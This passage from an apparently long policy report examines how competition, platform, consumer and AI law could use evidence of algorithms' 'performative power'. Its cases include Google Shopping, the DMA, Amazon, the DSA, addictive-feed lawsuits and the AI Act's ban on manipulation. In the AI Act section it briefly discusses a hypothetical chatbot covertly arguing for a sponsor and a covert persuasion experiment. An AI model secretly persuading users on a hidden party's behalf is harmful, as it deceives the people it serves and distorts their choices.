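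Even a group with a good cause may shift the burden to others. When Uber drivers create a shortage, passengers pay higher fares. Groups can also interfere with each other, as two would if they planted the same phrase with different labels. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to several groups acting on one system, and found that each group's success depends on their sizes and on how closely their goals agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gave guarantees of this kind and confirmed them on US Census data.

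Operators can also counter collective action. A phrase rare enough to influence a model is also easy to spot once someone looks for it, and a platform could delete it before training. DoorDash could stop raising the pay on orders that drivers decline. Collective action works best for people who are numerous, organised and regularly supplying data, such as drivers or fans. A defendant with a bail score or a family applying for a single loan has little data to withhold or alter, and usually no way to find others in the same position.

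## Competition, platform and AI law

A borrower or defendant who cannot organise with others may still be able to sue an operator or complain to a regulator. Competition law usually requires proof that a firm is powerful and has misused its power, while consumer and negligence law focus on how the firm treated people. None of the laws below uses performative power as a test, but several depend on what people would have done under a different system, which is what performative power measures.

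### Google Shopping

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits dominant firms from abusing their position. In June 2017 the European Commission, which enforces it, fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recount that Google had demoted rival services in its search results, often by several places, and reserved eye-catching boxes for its own.

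The Commission had to show that Google was dominant and that its conduct was capable of harming competition, but not that Google intended harm or that any rival had gone out of business. It can compel firms to hand over data, and it examined about 1.7 billion search queries, along with traffic records and experiments on how placement affects clicks. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on the fourth page of results.

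The Commission relied on three facts: shopping services depended heavily on visitors from Google, users mostly looked at the first few results, and rivals could not replace the visitors they lost. The first two also determine performative power over a site's traffic, as in the earlier example of a shopping site that could lose 30% of its visits.

Google argued that the Commission should have worked out separately what would have happened without the demotions and without the boxes. The EU's General Court rejected most of Google's challenge in 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in September 2024. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could consider the two practices together and prove causation with a range of evidence, without always constructing a counterfactual. It also held that a dominant firm does not automatically break the law by favouring its own services. The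 Commission has to show that the conduct departed from normal competition in the circumstances of the case.

The Commission ordered Google to treat rivals equally, and Google responded by letting them bid for places in its shopping boxes. Rivals say this did not end the abuse. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google has told a tribunal it did. Firms that sue for damages can rely on the Commission's decision to prove that Google broke the law, but they must still prove their losses. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay two price-comparison firms, Idealo and Producto, about €570 million.

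### Rules for gatekeepers

The Commission spent more than six years investigating Google Shopping, and the appeals lasted another seven. The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022 partly to act faster. The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", which the Commission identifies mainly by size, for example by whether a service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

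Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other firms. The Commission does not have to prove dominance, intent or any effect on competition. It can demand access to a gatekeeper's data and algorithms, and information about its tests.

In July 2026 the European Commission found that Google had broken this rule by favouring its own services in Google Search for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games (*Case DMA.100193*, 2026). The Commission had opened the case 28 months earlier and sent Google four requests for information. Google's parent company, Alphabet, maintained throughout that the changes it had made by March 2024 were enough.

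Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, reports that Google was fined €460 million over search and €430 million for breaking "anti-steering" rules in its app store. In those rules, "steering" means app developers telling customers about cheaper ways to buy, which is almost the opposite of what it means in this report.

Google had 60 days to comply or face daily penalties. On the day of the decision, Foo reported in *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* that the company was likely to avoid further fines because regulators were pleased with its progress. Within a week, rivals were preparing claims for damages, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026).

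The Commission has also ordered Google to share search data with rival search engines and OpenAI. In September 2026 Google challenged that order and asked an EU court to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). In Hardt and colleagues' model, an order like this could reduce Google's power for longer than a ban on one kind of ranking, because people would lose less by leaving Google if rivals used the data to build better search engines.

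In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give "strategic market status" to a firm with substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. It gave Google this status in general search in October 2025, in a designation that covers AI Overviews. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly and to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI summaries. The CMA can fine firms that break such requirements up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

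Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also lets the CMA order a designated firm to vary its usual conduct or perform a specified test, which would be very useful for measuring performative power. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to recruit 85 volunteers to test rearranged results, but the CMA could order Google to run the same test on millions of searches.

### Amazon's default offers and prices

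The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies in online superstores and in the marketplace services that sellers use. To win under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, they have to prove both monopoly power and conduct that excluded rivals. Evidence of intent can help a court interpret the conduct but is not enough by itself.

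One of the alleged practices works through the main buy button, which shoppers use for nearly 98% of purchases on Amazon. According to the FTC, if Amazon finds a seller's product at a lower price on another site, it may remove that seller's offer from the button. Sellers therefore raise their prices elsewhere, and shoppers pay more even if they never use Amazon. An experiment that measured only which offer Amazon's shoppers chose would miss the higher prices on other sites.

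The FTC also challenges Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing algorithm. It says Amazon used Nessie to predict which price rises other shops would match, then raised those prices and kept them high once the others had followed. The FTC puts Amazon's gain at more than $1 billion. Amazon says that it used Nessie to stop price-matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it has since scrapped the project.

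A judge allowed the federal claims against Amazon to proceed in 2024 and later scheduled a trial without a jury for February 2027. Each side can demand the other's records before trial. If Amazon loses, the court could order it to change its practices or its structure. In the EU, Amazon settled a related dispute in 2022. It promised to choose default offers by criteria that treat all sellers equally, and to display a second offer if it differs enough from the first in price or delivery.

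The FTC's other case against Amazon concerned the Prime subscription and did not require proof of a monopoly. The agency accused Amazon of enrolling people without clear consent and making it hard to cancel. American law requires online sellers to disclose the terms of such subscriptions, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

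### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers harms that have nothing to do with competition. Platforms must explain the main criteria by which they recommend content. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

- They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling.
- They must assess each year how their services, including their recommender systems, endanger such things as elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being.
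- They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an annual independent audit.

The Commission can prove a breach by showing that a platform failed in one of these duties, without identifying a harmed user or proving that the platform intended harm. It can demand data and explanations of algorithms, and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

In December 2025, the European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, fining X €120 million. It objected to the misleading design of X's blue verification badges, gaps in X's public archive of advertisements, and the obstacles X created for researchers. None of these findings concerned the effect of X's ranking, which the Commission was investigating separately.

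The European Commission's action against TikTok concerns steering more directly. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos, after the Commission began to investigate whether it was addictive. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main app broke the law by combining endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said that TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night. TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

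Users can also go to court themselves. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram back to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. Such a choice may do less than lawmakers hope, since Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on political attitudes when people already using X's algorithmic feed switched to a chronological one.

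Researchers can obtain unpublished data from these platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests and approved by a national regulator. The Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, list A/B test results as an example of data researchers may request. Those results could reveal effects too small for outsiders to detect, and what a firm knew when it chose a ranking. But researchers can only request data that exist, so they cannot use this right to make a platform test a milder feed.

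### Addictive feeds in American courts

Thousands of plaintiffs in the US, including families, school districts and states, have sued social media companies over harm to young people. The companies have relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields them from liability for what users post. The plaintiffs try to avoid this defense by suing over design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling.

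The first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a verdict ended in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had started using YouTube and Instagram as a child. She had to prove that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her mental health problems. Meta argued that those problems had other causes, including her family life. The jury found both companies liable and awarded her $6 million. Half of that was punitive damages, which required proof of conduct worse than carelessness. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

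The previous day a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case concerned child exploitation on Meta's platforms and what the company had told the public about safety, so it is weaker evidence about feeds. In both cases plaintiffs used internal company documents that outside researchers could not have demanded.

New York and California have passed laws that forbid platforms from giving children an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Roughly, both laws count a feed as addictive if it selects posts using information about the user, so a state does not have to prove that anyone became addicted. New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules.

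These laws face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its law. It reasoned that some personalised feeds may express a platform's own views while others may only respond to users' behaviour, so the industry could not block the restriction for every feed at once. An experiment that shows how strongly a feed affects people would not settle whether the feed expresses the platform's views, because speech can also affect people strongly.

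### Europe's proposed law on manipulative design

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Two months earlier it had proposed the KIDS Act, which concerns children online. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

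The DSA forbids platforms to deceive or manipulate users through the design of their interfaces. But it leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law covers, and it does not apply to ordinary online shops. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the new proposal would close this gap by forbidding any trader with an online interface to use designs that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An authority would have to prove only a likely effect, not an actual one.

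Another change could bring many more kinds of steering within consumer law. The law concerns practices that affect people's "transactional decisions", a term that suggests buying something. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that the proposal would make clear that continuing to use a service also counts as one. An experiment showing that autoplay led people to watch ten extra videos would then be evidence about a decision the law protects, even if nobody spent money.

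The proposal would ban ten manipulative designs, such as fake notifications. For autoplay, infinite scrolling and similar features, it would mostly require companies to provide an off switch. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features off by default.

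The default setting probably matters a great deal. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person's considered self could use an off switch before their impulsive self took over. But this protects only people who find the switch and think to use it, and if most people keep the default, the company still decides for them. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, also fears that companies will make the controls as tiresome as cookie banners and could cite an off switch as a defence against claims of manipulation.

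The rules on personalisation are also narrow. The proposal would ban personalised prices that are likely to cause harm, but only where a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a child or vulnerable. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising omits it.

The proposal would let the Commission itself investigate companies in large cross-border cases and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

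### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Someone who relies on the main provision has to establish all of the following:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or someone uses them with that aim, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
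3. They lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The operator does not have to intend the harm, so the ban could cover a system that learned to manipulate people even though nobody designed it to. A separate provision bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a significantly harmful way. National authorities enforce both bans and can demand documents from companies. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

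Ordinary commercial ranking can easily meet the third condition, since people often choose whatever a shop or search engine puts first, but it usually fails one of the others. For example, a marketplace might make a $33 kettle the default when an identical one costs $30. This is not obviously deceptive if shoppers can see the alternatives, and losing $3 is unlikely to be significant harm to any one buyer, although the ban also covers harm to groups. The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves manipulative.

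A chatbot that secretly argued for a sponsor would come closer to violating the ban, because its hidden instructions would be deceptive. But the covert campaign in Velez and colleagues' experiment moved support for a policy by only about one percentage point, which would be weak evidence of either distortion or significant harm. The case for a violation would be much stronger if a chatbot used similar methods to persuade someone to stop taking medicine.

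The AI Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for credit scoring, welfare benefits and parts of policing, border control and justice. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the largest social media platforms' recommender systems to the list, but negotiators left them out of the final law. These platforms therefore answer for their feeds mainly under the DSA. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

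### Challenging a public agency

Most of the laws above concern businesses. A person who objects to a public agency's system usually has to rely on data protection law, the constitution or judicial review, in which a court decides whether the agency acted lawfully.

With some exceptions, people in the EU have a right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. An agency might try to avoid this rule by having an official sign off each score. But in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Investigators could test this by changing the score on otherwise identical files. If officials' decisions consistently changed as well, that would be good evidence that they draw strongly on the score.

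People can also ask for an explanation of an automated decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet that a company cannot satisfy such a request by handing over a complicated formula. It suggested that the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. This would help a borrower who wants to correct a mistake, but would not reveal that the score itself raised the risk of default. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, with much the same limit.

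In policing, the AI Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban might not have covered Pasco County's list even if the sheriff's office had operated in Europe, because the office also counted arrests, and the ban exempts tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to crime.

Courts have sometimes required agencies to find out what their systems do. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, ruling that its intrusion into private life was unjustified because the public could not check how it worked. The same year, the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never taken reasonable steps to check the software for bias. The claimant did not have to prove bias. A similar duty to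 investigate whether a risk score causes the outcomes it predicts would help defendants, who rarely have the data to prove this themselves.

American law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but they can argue that an agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers or denied them due process. In 2016, in Eric Loomis's appeal against his sentence, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a risk score whose workings were a trade secret, provided that they received written warnings about its limits and the score did not determine the sentence. Michigan's unemployment claimants had more success in 2022, when the state's supreme court held that they could sue for damages over the violation of their constitutional rights.

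A court order to change an agency's tool may not change the agency's decisions. ICE's New York office, for example, kept detaining almost everyone after the 2020 court order about its risk tool. If a tool has little influence on officials, a judge who wants different outcomes has to regulate their decisions directly.

### Performative power as evidence

An estimate of performative power could help to prove part of a case under most of these laws, but never the whole of it.

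| Law | What an experiment could help to prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | How much traffic a ranking takes from rivals | Whether the firm is dominant and the conduct is an abuse |
| Digital Markets Act | Whether a new design still favours the gatekeeper | Whether the services compared are similar |
| Digital Services Act | How large a risk is, and whether a remedy reduces it | Which steps are reasonable |
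| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Whether a design changes what consumers do | Whether the change amounts to manipulation |
| AI Act | Whether a system changes people's decisions | Whether it impairs informed choice and causes significant harm |
| American negligence law | Whether a feature can cause harm | Whether the firm was careless and this plaintiff was harmed |
| Judicial review | Whether a tool affects officials' decisions | Whether those decisions are unlawful |

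An experiment provides the strongest evidence when it tests the conduct in dispute. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the European Commission's analysis of clicks in the Google Shopping case as ad hoc, and Google attacked the Commission's method on appeal. A regulator that published the design of its experiment before running it would be less open to that attack.

A measure of performative power is least useful when one person has to prove an individual injury. Suppose 10% of teenagers would develop a sleep disorder without autoplay and 14% develop one with it, and autoplay prevents nobody's disorder. The firm's power over this outcome is at least 0.04, which is 40,000 extra cases among a million teenagers. But of every 14 teenagers with the disorder, 10 would have developed it anyway, so the chance that autoplay caused any particular case is 4 in 14, or 29%. Civil courts generally require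 a probability above 50%. Average figures alone would meet that standard only if autoplay more than doubled the rate, so the plaintiff would need other evidence, such as medical records or a diary of nights spent watching. A regulator acting for the whole group would not have to prove which teenagers autoplay harmed.

For intent, a firm's records of its own past tests are much better evidence than a new experiment.

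### Should the law set a threshold?

Lawmakers could go further and make performative power a legal test, with special duties for any operator above a certain level. The main argument for this is that user numbers and market shares measure power only indirectly. A causal measure would also cover a small service with strong influence over its users, such as a lender whose borrowers have no alternative.

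But whether a firm crossed a threshold would depend on choices that the parties could dispute. The lender's power in the earlier examples ranged from 0.03 to 0.3, depending on which borrowers and forecasts counted, so a threshold of 0.1 might or might not cover it. Firms also need to know in advance which rules apply to them. A platform can count its users every month, but it can't be sure how much power it has, because another experiment might find a larger effect.

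A high measure of performative power can also reflect a good product. People click on a search engine's first result partly because they have learned to trust the engine, so it might gain performative power by becoming more reliable. A law that penalised performative power in itself would penalise that improvement, and would put a navigation service under suspicion even if it guided drivers honestly.

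These objections are strong enough to rule out liability based on power alone, but they matter much less if a high figure only triggers a duty to provide evidence. A regulator that found a large effect in a small experiment could order the operator to keep records of its tests, give researchers access to them, and test specified alternatives to its current system. The regulator would still need proof of harm or of a broken rule before imposing a penalty. A low figure should not exempt anyone, since an operator could produce one by testing only trivial changes.

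The CMA can already order the firms it designates to run such tests. To make the results useful in court, it would have to specify in advance the alternative system, the people to include, the outcome to measure and the length of the test. Otherwise the firm could choose a test too short to detect a slow change in people's habits, or measure clicks when the complaint is about lost sleep.
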